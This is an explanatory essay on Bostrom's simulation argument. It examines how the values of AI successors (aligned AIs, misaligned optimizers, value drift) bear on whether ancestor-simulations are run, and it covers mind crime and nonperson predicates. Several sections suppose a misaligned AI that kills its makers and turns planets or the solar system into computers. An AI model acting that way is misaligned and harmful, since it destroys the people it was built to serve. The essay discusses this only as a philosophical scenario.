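# How the values of AI successors determine whether human observers are ever simulated

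## The simulation argument and the part that values play in it

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published the simulation argument in 2003. He concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations at our level reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run detailed computer simulations of people like us, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation.

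The second claim concerns motives. A mature civilization could simulate its ancestors many times over, so whether it does depends on whether anyone in it wants to and is free to. Once a civilization has built AI more capable than itself, control of its resources could pass to an AI, or to digital minds with wants of their own. The second claim would then depend on what that successor values. Nobody has observed such a successor, so the literature, which consists of philosophy papers and informal essays, relies on argument alone.

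### Conscious minds on computers

The argument in Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) needs one assumption from the philosophy of mind, which he calls substrate-independence. This is the view that mental states can arise in any physical system that carries out the right computations, so silicon processors could have them as well as brains. Bostrom does not defend the assumption, which he grants is "not entirely uncontroversial", but he needs only a weak version of it. The assumption need not be a necessary truth, and a machine that merely behaves like a human need not be conscious. The argument requires only that a program would have experiences if it copied the computational structure of a human brain in enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells).

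Some philosophers doubt that a simulation could be conscious. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in *Analysis* that accepts the assumption, cites Claus Beisbart as a sceptic. For anyone who thinks no simulation could be conscious, the argument fails here, because simulations would contain no observers to count.

Bostrom calls a civilization *posthuman* once it has acquired most of the technology that known physics and the limits of material and energy allow, whether that takes decades or hundreds of thousands of years. An *ancestor-simulation* is a computer simulation of a civilization's history, or a variation on it, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious.

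How expensive would one be? For the human brain Bostrom cites one estimate of about 10^14 operations per second, which scales up from a well-understood piece of the retina, and another of 10^16 to 10^17, which comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. He multiplies by 100 billion humans, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year, and arrives at 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The multiplication in his footnote really comes to more than ten times that, roughly 10^34 to 10^37. This makes no difference to the argument, which tolerates errors of several orders of magnitude.)

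Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, based on mechanisms that engineers already understand. By his figures, it could simulate the whole of human mental history with at most a millionth of the operations it performs in one second. A posthuman civilization might build a great many of these computers.

The estimate covers brains but not the world around them. Bostrom thinks simulating that world would take little computation by comparison, since the simulators only have to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong. They can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when somebody looks. If somebody notices an error, the simulators can edit that person's memory or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again.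 They may, however, have to model computers inside the simulation down to the individual logic element, because users check the results. Critics, most recently F. Vazza in a 2025 manuscript on the astrophysical constraints, still object that nobody could simulate a whole universe. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that the argument only requires a world that looks real to its inhabitants.

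### Why one of the three claims must hold

Bostrom turns this into a formula. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. Each civilization then contributes H unsimulated people on average. It also contributes f_P × N × H simulated ones, because a fraction f_P of civilizations get far enough to run simulations, and each of their N simulations replays a history with H people in it. The share of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations is therefore

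f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H)

and H cancels. Bostrom next splits N in two. He writes f_I for the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I for the average number that the interested ones run. Since the rest run none, N = f_I × N_I, and the formula becomes

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The estimates of how much computation simulations require imply that N_I is enormous. If neither f_P nor f_I is close to zero, the product f_P f_I N_I is also enormous, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and f_sim is close to one. So at least one of the three claims must hold: f_P ≈ 0, f_I ≈ 0, or f_sim ≈ 1. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is a disjunction, and f_I ≈ 0 is the *second disjunct*.

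"Close to zero" has to mean a smaller number than readers might expect. Suppose that N_I is one million and that one in ten civilizations becomes posthuman. One million is modest, because on Bostrom's figures a single planet-sized computer could simulate that many human histories in a second.

| Posthuman civilizations that run simulations (f_I) | f_P f_I N_I | Observers who live in simulations (f_sim) |
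|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Even if 99 out of 100 mature civilizations found the idea repugnant, the second disjunct would therefore still be far from true. The larger N_I is, the rarer the exceptions would have to be for it to hold.

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the step in which H cancels is mistaken because it relies on an unstated assumption that civilizations that run simulations have populations similar to those that never do. Suppose, for example, that only two civilizations ever exist. One dies out after a million billion people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after 100 billion people and runs 100 simulations of its past. The formula puts 98 percent of observers in simulations, but the true figure is about 1 percent.

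Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the two kinds of civilization do not differ in population by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of a millionfold is enough. The second uses what we know about our place in history. Each of us can count only the people in a matching position, such as the person whose birth was the billionth-nearest to the invention of the first 1 MHz processor, and a history contains at most one such person however long it lasts. Wehr (2017), who tried to formalize both repairs in predicate logic, claims that each still contains errors and that the corrected versions are less impressive than the originals seemed. The simple formula is good enough for working out what follows from f_I.

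### From a fraction to a credence

So far the formula yields a fact about a population, and it takes a further step to reach what any one person should believe. Bostrom takes it with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose that a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and that you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more likely, or less likely, than other people's to be simulated ones. Then your credence, or degree of belief, that you live in a simulation should be x. In symbols:

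Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom compares this to a question about genetics. Suppose x percent of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk DNA", the sequence has no noticeable effect, and you have never had your DNA sequenced. You should be x percent confident that you carry it, even though the carriers' lives differ from one another's and from yours. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) gives a simpler example. If one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, a smoker with no other relevant information should put their own chance at one in fifteen. Bostrom also argues that if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins.

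The principle covers only uncertainty about *which observer one is*, not uncertainty about what the world as a whole is like, so it does not justify giving the three disjuncts a third each. Bostrom did suggest in 2003 that people spread their credence roughly evenly over them, but his separate reason was that nobody knows enough to favour one. He does not conclude that we live in a simulation, though many readers think he does. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) thought a credence of around 20 percent that we do was reasonable. Twenty years later, in the FAQ, he said only that the probability is "substantial". He also remarks there that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which disjunct is true, but that they pick different ones.

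Some objections apply to the argument as a whole. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, considers five readings of the indifference principle and finds that none supports the step Bostrom needs, whereas Thomas calls this type of principle "relatively uncontroversial". Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, objects that Bostrom's reasoning is selectively sceptical, because it relies on our observations to establish what computers can do and then casts doubt on whether the world we observe is the basic one. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges the first two disjuncts into one hypothesis, gives it even odds against the alternative, and gets a probability of just under 50 percent that we live in a simulation, provided humanity has not started running such simulations itself. That result depends heavily on the initial even odds. All three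 disputes concern how confident we should be that *we* are simulated, and none of them settles whether mature civilizations would want to simulate anyone.

### The term that depends on what posthumans want

Of the three quantities in the final formula, only f_I depends directly on what posthumans want. f_P depends on whether civilizations survive, and Bostrom's main worry is a powerful and dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanobots that feed on organic matter. N_I depends mostly on hardware. Keener simulators would run more simulations, but Bostrom estimates that a posthuman civilization would have so much computing power that it could run a huge number with a minute fraction of its resources.

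The definition of f_I is broader than the word "interested" suggests. Bostrom counts a civilization as interested if even one individual in it wants to run ancestor-simulations and has the resources to run a significant number of them. Read literally, this includes a civilization where the law prevents that individual from acting. But Bostrom treats an effective ban as one way f_I could be near zero, so "interested" has to mean interested and free to act. His shorter restatements leave out this condition. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, describes the second disjunct as almost all mature civilizations losing interest, but it also covers civilizations whose would-be simulators are prevented from acting.

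Humans have many motives for running ancestor-simulations. In *Why Make a Matrix?* Bostrom imagines historians who want to know what would have happened if Napoleon's wars had ended differently, artists who create worlds as works of art, and a tourist industry that sells holidays in the past. In a mailing-list reply titled *Re: New website: The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2001) added nostalgia and a habitat for diseased or uploaded people. Many people alive today would run such simulations if they had the money and the machines. For f_I to be near zero, something must remove or block these motives in virtually every civilization that matures, and Bostrom describes two ways this might happen.

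One possible reason is moral. Advanced civilizations might all conclude that running ancestor-simulations is wrong because of the suffering it inflicts on the people inside. Bostrom is not persuaded, because from our present point of view it is unclear that creating a human race is immoral, and most of us think it is good that ours exists. He adds that moral agreement would not be enough, since a civilization can condemn something and still contain people who do it. It would also need a social structure that enforces the ban. This is a severe requirement because, by his estimates, an offender with a planet-sized computer would need it for only a small fraction of a second. A police force that caught most offenders would barely change f_I.

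The other way is for posthumans in general to lose the desire to simulate their past. They may regard many human wants as silly. They may already know so much that they would learn nothing from such a simulation, and if they want pleasure, they can get it far more efficiently by stimulating the reward centres of their brains. This change needs no enforcement, but it has to reach almost every individual in almost every posthuman civilization. Bostrom hedges it with "maybe" and "perhaps" throughout, and he shows that it is conceivable without giving any reason to think it likely. He also considers only science and recreation, and not other motives such as nostalgia.

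*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds fear to these two reasons. Beings who cannot rule out that they are simulated have to consider the computer they may be running on and the people who control it. If they start simulations of their own, and the people in those start more, the load on that computer grows until it fails or its owners shut down the simulations causing the load. Prudent civilizations would therefore run no simulations, whatever they thought about the ethics. The argument works best for agents who care about their own survival and take seriously the idea that they are simulated, and some successors may not.

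Bostrom argues that if the second disjunct is true, posthuman societies will not contain "relatively wealthy independent agents" who have the full range of human-like desires and are free to act on them. Given enough such agents, some would run ancestor-simulations, and a few would be enough to make the disjunct false. So nearly every mature civilization must lack at least one part of that description. Perhaps nobody commands such resources privately, or those who do no longer want what humans want, or somebody stops them. Each of these would make a mature civilization very different from any society that humans have lived in.

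The corollary holds in only one direction. A society without such agents might still run ancestor-simulations, because something with quite inhuman desires could have its own uses for them. This possibility hardly figures in the 2003 paper, where the simulators are mostly descendants of humans who have either kept human interests or lost them. It matters a great deal when the simulators could be AIs.

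### Kinds of successor, and two kinds of value

The *AI transition* is the period in which a civilization builds AI that surpasses it and control of its future is settled. Whatever controls the civilization's resources afterwards is its *AI successor*. An *aligned AI* acts on its makers' intentions or values. It might forbid the simulation of people who suffer, or the civilization it serves might decide to run simulations for some purpose that civilization thinks good. A *misaligned optimizer* pursues a goal its makers did not intend and gives human welfare no intrinsic weight. It may have no use for people, or it may simulate whole civilizations to predict what rivals will do. A posthuman society may also undergo *value drift*, in which its wants change gradually, without a takeover, until its founders would not recognize them. Bostrom's definitions don't specify whether a civilization that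 loses control to a misaligned AI counts as extinct or posthuman, and his f_I is an average over however many successors of each kind there are.

The distinction between terminal and instrumental value explains why these cases differ. An agent that wants something for its own sake values it terminally, and an agent that wants something as a means to something else values it instrumentally. The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this with a shopper who takes the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the keys and the drive lose their instrumental value. Agents can also value unexpected things instrumentally. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits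 of pi. It would build a great many factories because factories make computers, even though it doesn't value factories for their own sake.

Ancestor-simulations can be valued for their own sake or as a means to something else. A posthuman who recreates an old city out of nostalgia wants the simulation for its own sake and will stop when the nostalgia fades. A historian who runs the same program to settle a question about the past will stop once she finds an easier way to settle it, even if she is still fond of the past. Bostrom's suggestion that posthuman science would have nothing to learn from simulations implies that they would lose their instrumental value, at least for science. Without a ban, f_I will be near zero only if hardly anyone wants ancestor-simulations for their own sake and hardly anyone has another goal that makes them worth the computing time. An AI with no interest in human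 beings meets the first condition from the start. Whether it meets the second depends on what it is trying to do and what it needs to find out.

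## Whether an AI takeover counts as extinction or as a successor civilization

Suppose an AI kills every human, then spreads to other stars and turns their planets into computers. This might support the first disjunct, f_P ≈ 0, because humanity died before it reached technological maturity. Or it might bear on the second disjunct, f_I ≈ 0, instead, because a mature civilization exists and the only uncertainty is whether it wants to run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom has worded the first disjunct in two ways, and how the takeover is classified depends on which wording is used.

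### Two wordings of the first disjunct

In the abstract of the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that "the human species is very likely to go extinct" before it reaches a posthuman stage. In the conclusion, the claim is instead that the "fraction of human-level civilizations" that reach this stage is close to zero. If AIs usually kill their makers, the version about species is true, but the version about civilizations may still be false, because something that began as a human-level civilization has gone on to acquire posthuman technology.

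Bostrom has kept the species wording for more than twenty years. It appears in his 2001 draft, in the repair by Bostrom and Kulczycki, and at the top of his 2025 FAQ. Elsewhere he speaks of civilizations going extinct. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), his first possibility is that nearly all human-level civilizations "go extinct before becoming posthuman", and he said much the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast. This wording leaves open whether a civilization is extinct if its machines carry on without it.

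The wordings agree about most disasters, such as a meteor that kills everyone. They disagree about AI takeover, and also about a collapse of technological civilization that leaves primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. Bostrom lists such a collapse as a way for the first disjunct to be true, although the species would survive it.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. In a longer essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that a species can go extinct by turning into something else, as well as by dying out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". If everyone on Earth uploaded their mind to a computer and the uploads later reached technological maturity, Homo sapiens would arguably have gone extinct before the posthuman stage, but the outcome would be a success by any measure that f_P was meant to capture. So the species wording only makes sense if "extinct"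 means dying out with no meaningful replacement, and the dispute about takeovers is whether an AI can be a meaningful replacement for the people it killed.

### The case for extinction

Much of Bostrom's language suggests that an AI takeover can't count as a successor civilization. He describes the posthuman stage as one where *humankind* has acquired the technology, and he calls the simulators our "descendants". He also infers from f_P ≈ 0 that we should be nearly certain of a hypothesis he calls DOOM, that humankind will go extinct before it becomes posthuman. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines a posthuman civilization as a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become", which excludes an AI that kills us.

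There is also a practical reason to count an AI takeover as extinction. Most people who ask about the first disjunct want to know whether they and their children have a future, and the survival of an AI civilization would not reassure them. On this reading, an AI takeover is a clear case of the first disjunct, and classifying it as a posthuman civilization that lost interest in simulations would grossly understate what happened to humanity.

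I think these are good reasons to call a takeover a catastrophe, but weaker reasons to set f_P to zero, because f_P is a term in a formula for counting observers.

### The case for a successor civilization

In his 2002 classification of disasters, Bostrom counts some hostile AIs as posthuman. He lists badly programmed superintelligence both among the "bangs", in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct, and among the "shrieks", in which some form of posthumanity arises but realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a footnote he considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and remarks that unless it were quite limited, it would itself count as "some form of posthumanity".

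In Bostrom's example of a "bang", his term for a sudden extinction, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example is odd because humanity is gone, but a computer far larger than the planet-sized one in his simulation argument now exists. Whether that computer ever simulates anyone depends on what the AI's goals lead it to calculate.

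The formula gives a stronger reason. Suppose there are 1,000 human-level civilizations with equal populations. In 100 of them, everyone dies and nothing replaces them. In the other 900, an AI kills its makers and reaches technological maturity, and nine of these AIs each run a million ancestor-simulations. There are then nine million simulated histories and 1,000 unsimulated ones, so about 99.99 percent of observers live in simulations.

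If the AIs count as posthuman civilizations, then f_P is 0.9, f_I is 0.01 and N_I is one million. Their product is 9,000, and the formula gives the right answer. If the takeovers count as extinctions, f_P is zero and the formula wrongly implies that nobody is in a simulation, because it assumes that only civilizations counted in f_P run simulations.

Suppose that none of the 900 AIs runs any simulations of human observers. Both readings then give the correct share, zero, and differ only in whether f_P or f_I makes it zero. The number of simulated observers depends on whether anything has the computing power and how that power is used, not on what happened to the humans who had it before. An AI that kept a few thousand humans alive on a reserve would make the species wording false, but it could run the same programs as an AI that kept none.

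Whether an AI takeover counts as extinction also affects what people can infer from the trilemma. In the FAQ, Bostrom reasons that if we discovered hazards that destroy practically every advanced civilization, the first disjunct would become more likely and the other two less likely. This inference holds for hazards that leave no successors. If the hazard is AI takeover, the discovery would not by itself show that simulations are rare, because that would also depend on what the AIs tend to do afterwards.

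Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we may hope to be simulated, since that would make the first disjunct less probable. But if our simulators could be AIs that killed their makers, their existence is much weaker evidence that civilizations like ours survive.

### Turchin's rewording

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, give yet another version of the first disjunct, that humanity will die out before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to run detailed simulations. They present this as a summary of Bostrom's argument, not a correction, but it changes how an AI takeover is classified. If such an AI kills us, it existed before we died out, so the disjunct is false and the takeover falls under the question of the AI's values.

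The rewording has a problem with timing. An AI might be able to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, long before it could simulate anyone. Humanity would then have died out before a sufficiently powerful AI existed, and the disjunct would be true even if the same AI built planet-sized computers a century later. It would be better to ask whether such an AI *ever* exists, whether or not humans are still alive at the time.

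Turchin and colleagues avoid the difficulty in a second version, which they call the Universal Simulation Argument. They argue that either we live in a simulation or things that create simulations are at most extremely rare in the universe. They explicitly include civilizations, AIs and processes with no agent behind them, so the argument covers an AI takeover however it is classified. But this version merges Bostrom's first two disjuncts, so it no longer separates a universe where civilizations die from one where they mature and have other interests. Determining how much depends on values requires separating these cases again.

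### Whose ancestors?

One could also exclude AIs from the calculation by arguing that, even if a mature AI counts as a posthuman civilization, its simulations of people are not *ancestor*-simulations, because people are not its ancestors. Bostrom's abstract refers to posthumans who simulate "their evolutionary history (or variations thereof)". *Existential Risks* describes the simulated people as the sort of creatures the simulators evolved from, and an AI did not biologically evolve from anyone.

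The phrase "or variations thereof" allows the simulated history to differ from the real one, so a world in which Napoleon won would qualify. But it must still be a variation on the simulators' own history, so the phrase does little to show that human history counts as an AI's own. A better argument is that humans built the AI, so human history is part of the explanation of how it came to exist. In an interview on the podcast Young and Profiting, Bostrom spoke of a mature civilization simulating people like its "historical predecessors", a description that easily fits the humans who built an AI.

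The body of Bostrom's 2003 paper defines an "ancestor-simulation" as a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, with no condition on who runs it. The formula for f_sim, the fraction of observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations, doesn't depend on who runs them either. A simulated person has those experiences whether human descendants or an AI runs the simulation.

Kinship with humans matters indirectly. According to the FAQ, the original paper concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and it is less clear whether a principle of indifference applies across very different observers. Simulators who recreate their own past produce people much like the unsimulated people who lived in it. An AI that took over from humans can do this as well as human descendants could. But if it simulates creatures quite unlike us, they may not belong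 in the count.

Turchin and colleagues extend the argument to simulators with no connection to humanity, including alien AIs that study how other civilizations develop. Bostrom answers the suggestion of alien simulators by defining whoever built the computer as our "home" civilization, but this definition doesn't show how common such simulators are. Turchin and colleagues argue that an infinite universe would contain many different approaches to simulation, but alien simulators would affect the share only if they produced enough human-type observers.

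An AI might also simulate only part of history. Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulators interested in the fate of civilizations would cover roughly 150 years, from the early twentieth century to the arrival of superintelligent AI. Such a simulation contains fewer people than a full ancestor-simulation, so it should count for less. Bostrom makes the same adjustment for simulations of a single mind, since it would take about 100 billion of them to match one ancestor-simulation. By that standard, a simulation of only the roughly eight billion people alive today would count as 8 percent of an ancestor-simulation.

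### Three outcomes of a failed transition

The terms "AI takeover" and "extinction" each cover outcomes that allow very different numbers of simulations, so it helps to separate collapse with no successor, takeover by an AI that later fails or stays small, and takeover by an AI that reaches technological maturity.

| Outcome | Human species extinct before a posthuman stage? | Does a mature civilization exist? | Ancestor-simulations |
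|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with no successor | Only if nobody survives | No | None |
| Takeover by an AI that fails or stays small | Only if it kills everyone | No | Few or none |
| Takeover by a mature AI | Only if it kills everyone | Yes | Depends on what it values |

Collapse is the simplest case. It lowers f_P, and nobody's values matter because nobody is left with the means to act on them. The same is true if an AI kills its makers and then breaks down because it can't keep the power stations running.

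An AI that survives but stays small is harder to classify, because even a small AI might run many simulations. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. A billion of them would fit in a cube about ten metres on a side. If one instruction does roughly the work of one operation in Bostrom's estimates, they could run a complete ancestor-simulation in 17 minutes to 12 days on his published total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The corrected total makes that more than ten times as long. If every human-level civilization ended with an AI that ran three such simulations, three quarters of all observers with human-type experiences would be simulated. An AI with this kind of hardware could therefore affect the share of observers who are simulated without ever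 leaving Earth. To be safely negligible, it would have to stop developing technology well before it could build such hardware.

With a mature AI, hardware is no longer the constraint. Bostrom's 2009 chapter describes a hypothetical sphere of technology that expands from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. From outside, it might look simple and predictable regardless of what lives and experiences, if any, it contained. A civilization that kept control of its AI and one that lost it could both produce such a sphere. Both would add to f_P, but their effects on f_I might be completely different.

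Bostrom does not discuss this case in the 2025 FAQ, although he assumes there that the simulators would be superintelligent. Christian, in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, a 2026 article for the news site Futurism, asks whether an AI that wiped out humankind would build a simulation of its own, and whether it would simulate its human ancestors or its creation by them. In the remarks he quotes from a recent interview, Bostrom addresses a different question, whether developing AI would be good for people alive now. Whether the AI kills us matters a great deal to that question, but it affects the number of simulated observers only if AIs that kill their makers have different values from AIs that don't.

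## An aligned AI that forbids simulating people who suffer

An AI that leaves its makers alive and in charge might still run no ancestor-simulations, because it shares their moral objections to running them. Such an AI is aligned to its makers' values and not just obedient, since an obedient AI would run the simulations if they asked. If nearly every mature civilization hands its future to an AI with this objection, f_I is close to zero and the second disjunct is true, however much computing power these civilizations have.

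The objection has four steps:

1. A faithful simulation of human history contains people who suffer as much as the originals did, because the simulation reproduces their experiences along with their behavior.
2. These people cannot consent. They do not exist until the program starts, and asking them afterwards would spoil the history.
3. It is wrong to make people suffer severely without their consent when nothing forces one to do it.
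4. An AI that accepts this will not run the simulation, and if it has the power, it will stop anyone else from running one.

An AI that forbids simulating people who suffer could still allow ancestor-simulations if nobody in them suffered. Bostrom mentions simulators who skip parts of a person's life and supply false memories of them. If they skipped every painful part, people would remember suffering that never happened. He calls this a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, and adds that you can only take it seriously while you are not suffering. He also considers "shadow-people", who behave like humans but have no experiences, though he says it isn't obvious that such beings are possible.

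Consent is also possible in some cases. Bradford Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests that moving a test into a simulation could make it more ethical, for instance by letting participants consent. A posthuman might likewise agree to live through an ancestor's life with their own memories suppressed. But a complete ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion lives, including those of children who died of smallpox, and somebody would have to volunteer for each one.

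### Pearce's version

David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, argues that humanity should use technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and he predicts that this will happen. One objection to his prediction uses the simulation argument. If we probably live in an ancestor-simulation, our descendants either brought suffering back or never got rid of it. Pearce replies in *Objections*, a page on his website HedWeb, that posthumans who had abolished suffering would not recreate it. He therefore takes the suffering in our world as strong evidence that our descendants will never run conscious ancestor-simulations.

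Pearce thinks the idea of running an ancestor-simulation sounds plausible only because of how people describe it. Such a simulation would recreate Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches, and he asks whether our descendants are likely to want that. The simulators would also deceive everyone inside about the nature of their world. He suggests that if they only wanted to know how their ancestors behaved, they could model the behavior without creating the experiences, as meteorologists model a storm without producing rain.

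His other main argument concerns opportunity cost. Unless computing power is infinite, simulators who run a history use resources that they could have used to simulate a paradise. This is true even if ancestor-simulations need little computing power, because a paradise with the same number of people should need roughly the same amount. Simulators who care about the happiness of simulated people would give up about 100 billion excellent lives each time they replayed human history. The argument is much weaker for a historian who wants to know how Napoleon could have won, since a paradise would teach her nothing about that.

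Pearce expects posthumans to care about suffering because he regards empathy as part of intelligence. He thinks someone who doesn't know what it is like to burn at the stake is missing a fact about the world, and that posthumans will miss fewer facts than we do. This is the weakest part of his case, because a torturer may understand pain very well and inflict it for that reason. Posthumans would also have to want to prevent the suffering they understand. Alignment to human moral values might give them that motive even if intelligence alone might not.

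Pearce admits that his reasoning is "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof". He also considers the reply that posthuman motives are unfathomable, so we can't rule anything out. He answers that if we know nothing about their motives, we have no reason to expect them to choose ancestor-simulations out of an immense range of possible activities. That may be true of any one posthuman, but the second disjunct is about whole civilizations. If each posthuman had a one-in-a-billion chance of running an ancestor-simulation, about ten in a civilization of ten billion would run one.

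Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, applies Pearce's philosophy to the trilemma. He argues that a society that adopted it would be morally bound not to simulate our era, because an accurate simulation would have to include the wars, bigotry and torture. He then asks whether the society would also have a duty to create vast numbers of simulated people and give them long, perhaps immortal, lives of bliss. If it did, most minds might be simulated while the second disjunct remained true. These simulated people would not have experiences like ours, so anyone who has felt pain, even a toothache, could infer that they are not in such a simulation.

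### Whether creating a human race is wrong

Bostrom's reply to the moral case challenges step 3. He says it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral. Most people are glad that humanity exists, and simulated people might be just as glad. Pearce anticipates this answer. He attributes our satisfaction with life partly to a heritable bias toward the status quo, and points out that we care for children with genetic diseases but do not set out to create more of them.

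The disagreement is largely about what to compare the simulation with. If the alternative is that the simulated people never exist, a ban doesn't benefit most of them, because it prevents lives they would have thought worth living. Their lack of consent can't settle the matter, since nobody consents to being born. If the alternative is a simulation without smallpox or war, the simulators look much worse, because they had a choice no human parent has had. But that simulation would contain different people, so the ban still wouldn't benefit those whose suffering was the reason for it.

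A successor that cares about simulated people therefore has enough reason to ban creating them only if it also believes that it is wrong to create worse lives when it could create better ones, or that some lives are so bad that no benefit to other people can justify creating them. The second belief supports a ban more strongly, because any faithful simulation of history includes people whose short lives consisted mostly of pain. Both beliefs are controversial, and an AI that faithfully reflected what most people think today might agree with Bostrom. It would forbid ancestor-simulations only if its makers already objected to them, or if it expected its makers to object after further thought.

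Bostrom also describes a pressure that might lead different civilizations to behave ethically. If nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everyone has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the civilization in base reality would then have a selfish reason to behave well, although it has no simulators. But it is hard to derive a ban on ancestor-simulations from this, because any simulators run simulations themselves and may well approve of the practice.

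### Mind crime

A successor that refused to run ancestor-simulations on purpose might still create simulated people by accident. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term *mind crime* for moral harm that takes place inside an AI's computations, for instance because they contain conscious beings who suffer. Such harm could occur even if the AI behaved perfectly in the outside world. *Mindcrime introduction*, an explanatory page on the Alignment Forum, uses models of an airplane to illustrate how an AI could create such beings by accident. A rough model contains little more than the shape and the engine power, but an engineer needs one that reproduces the flow of air over the wings. Similarly, a very accurate model of a person may have to reproduce so much of that person's thinking that the model is conscious.

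An aligned AI would have many reasons to model people, because it has to understand them to help them. According to Arbital's *Mindcrime*, even reading the instructions for a toaster oven can involve modeling the mind of whoever wrote them. The AI might also test many hypotheses about each person and delete the ones that fail. A more efficient AI could work with probabilities over many possible people without computing any of them in full, but parts of such a model might still be detailed enough to be conscious.

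These models may not count as observers like us. Arbital separates mind crime from the simulation hypothesis because a model of a human could be conscious without having experiences like the human's. Such models would be victims, but they would not affect f_sim. If their experiences did resemble ours, the numbers could be very large. By Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could run at least 10^25 human minds at once. If it devoted a millionth of its capacity to conscious models of people for one hour, that hour would contain more human experience than 200 ancestor-simulations. Saad thinks we are quite likely to create conscious minds unintentionally in this general way. If large simulations with conscious inhabitants become feasible, he gives about a 40 percent chance that we run thousands of them without believing the inhabitants are conscious.

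An AI that cares about mind crime has to restrict how it thinks as well as what it does. It may have to accept worse predictions about the people it serves, and it needs some way to recognize which computations to avoid.

### The nonperson predicate

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, proposed a test for this purpose, which he called a *nonperson predicate*. The test takes a computation c and returns 0 or 1. It must return 1 for every person, and for anything else it may return either, so that

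if P(c) = 0, then c is not a person.

A result of 1 only means "don't know". A 0 from any one test is enough to clear a computation, so an AI could use several such tests together and run only the models that at least one had cleared. The designers wouldn't need a complete theory of consciousness, only enough knowledge to be certain that consciousness is absent in a useful range of cases.

It is easy to write a useless test that satisfies the definition, such as one that always returns 1. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a rule that rocks are okay and everything else might be a person. A useful test has to clear models that predict human beings well. In 2008, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test.

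The test can't clear whole categories of program. Arbital points out that even a model of gravity could contain a person, since a large enough system of gravitating bodies could encode a computer running one. If the test wrongly clears some conscious models of humans, an AI seeking accurate predictions will tend to choose them, because they may well be the best predictors available. The test must also avoid creating a person while it examines a program.

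If the designers ask the AI to work out what a person is, it might commit mind crime in the process, according to Arbital. To predict what humans would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, the AI might run detailed models of humans thinking about it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues in the discussion there that a much cruder understanding is enough to avoid the worst offenses. In his view, an AI would soon realize that people dislike the idea of literal simulations of themselves, and it could ask about doubtful cases. He thinks an AI that could overpower humanity but could not work this out would be catastrophic for other reasons. Yudkowsky is not convinced that an AI can learn to recognize mind crime without committing a lot of it first.

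Christiano's answer seems good enough for ancestor-simulations. On the simulation argument's assumptions, a program that copies human brains synapse by synapse is as clear a case of personhood as a program could be, so an AI can refuse to run it without knowing exactly where personhood begins. The nonperson predicate matters more for the AI's private models and for inspecting other people's programs, since somebody could hide an ancestor-simulation inside a program that looks innocent.

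If programs could not be conscious, there would be nothing to hide or forbid. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness is inseparable from life. If Seth is right, a predicate that returns 0 for every program on an ordinary computer is correct, and the simulation argument fails. Most specialists seem to disagree. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, and their median probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle was 90 percent.

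### Enforcement by a singleton

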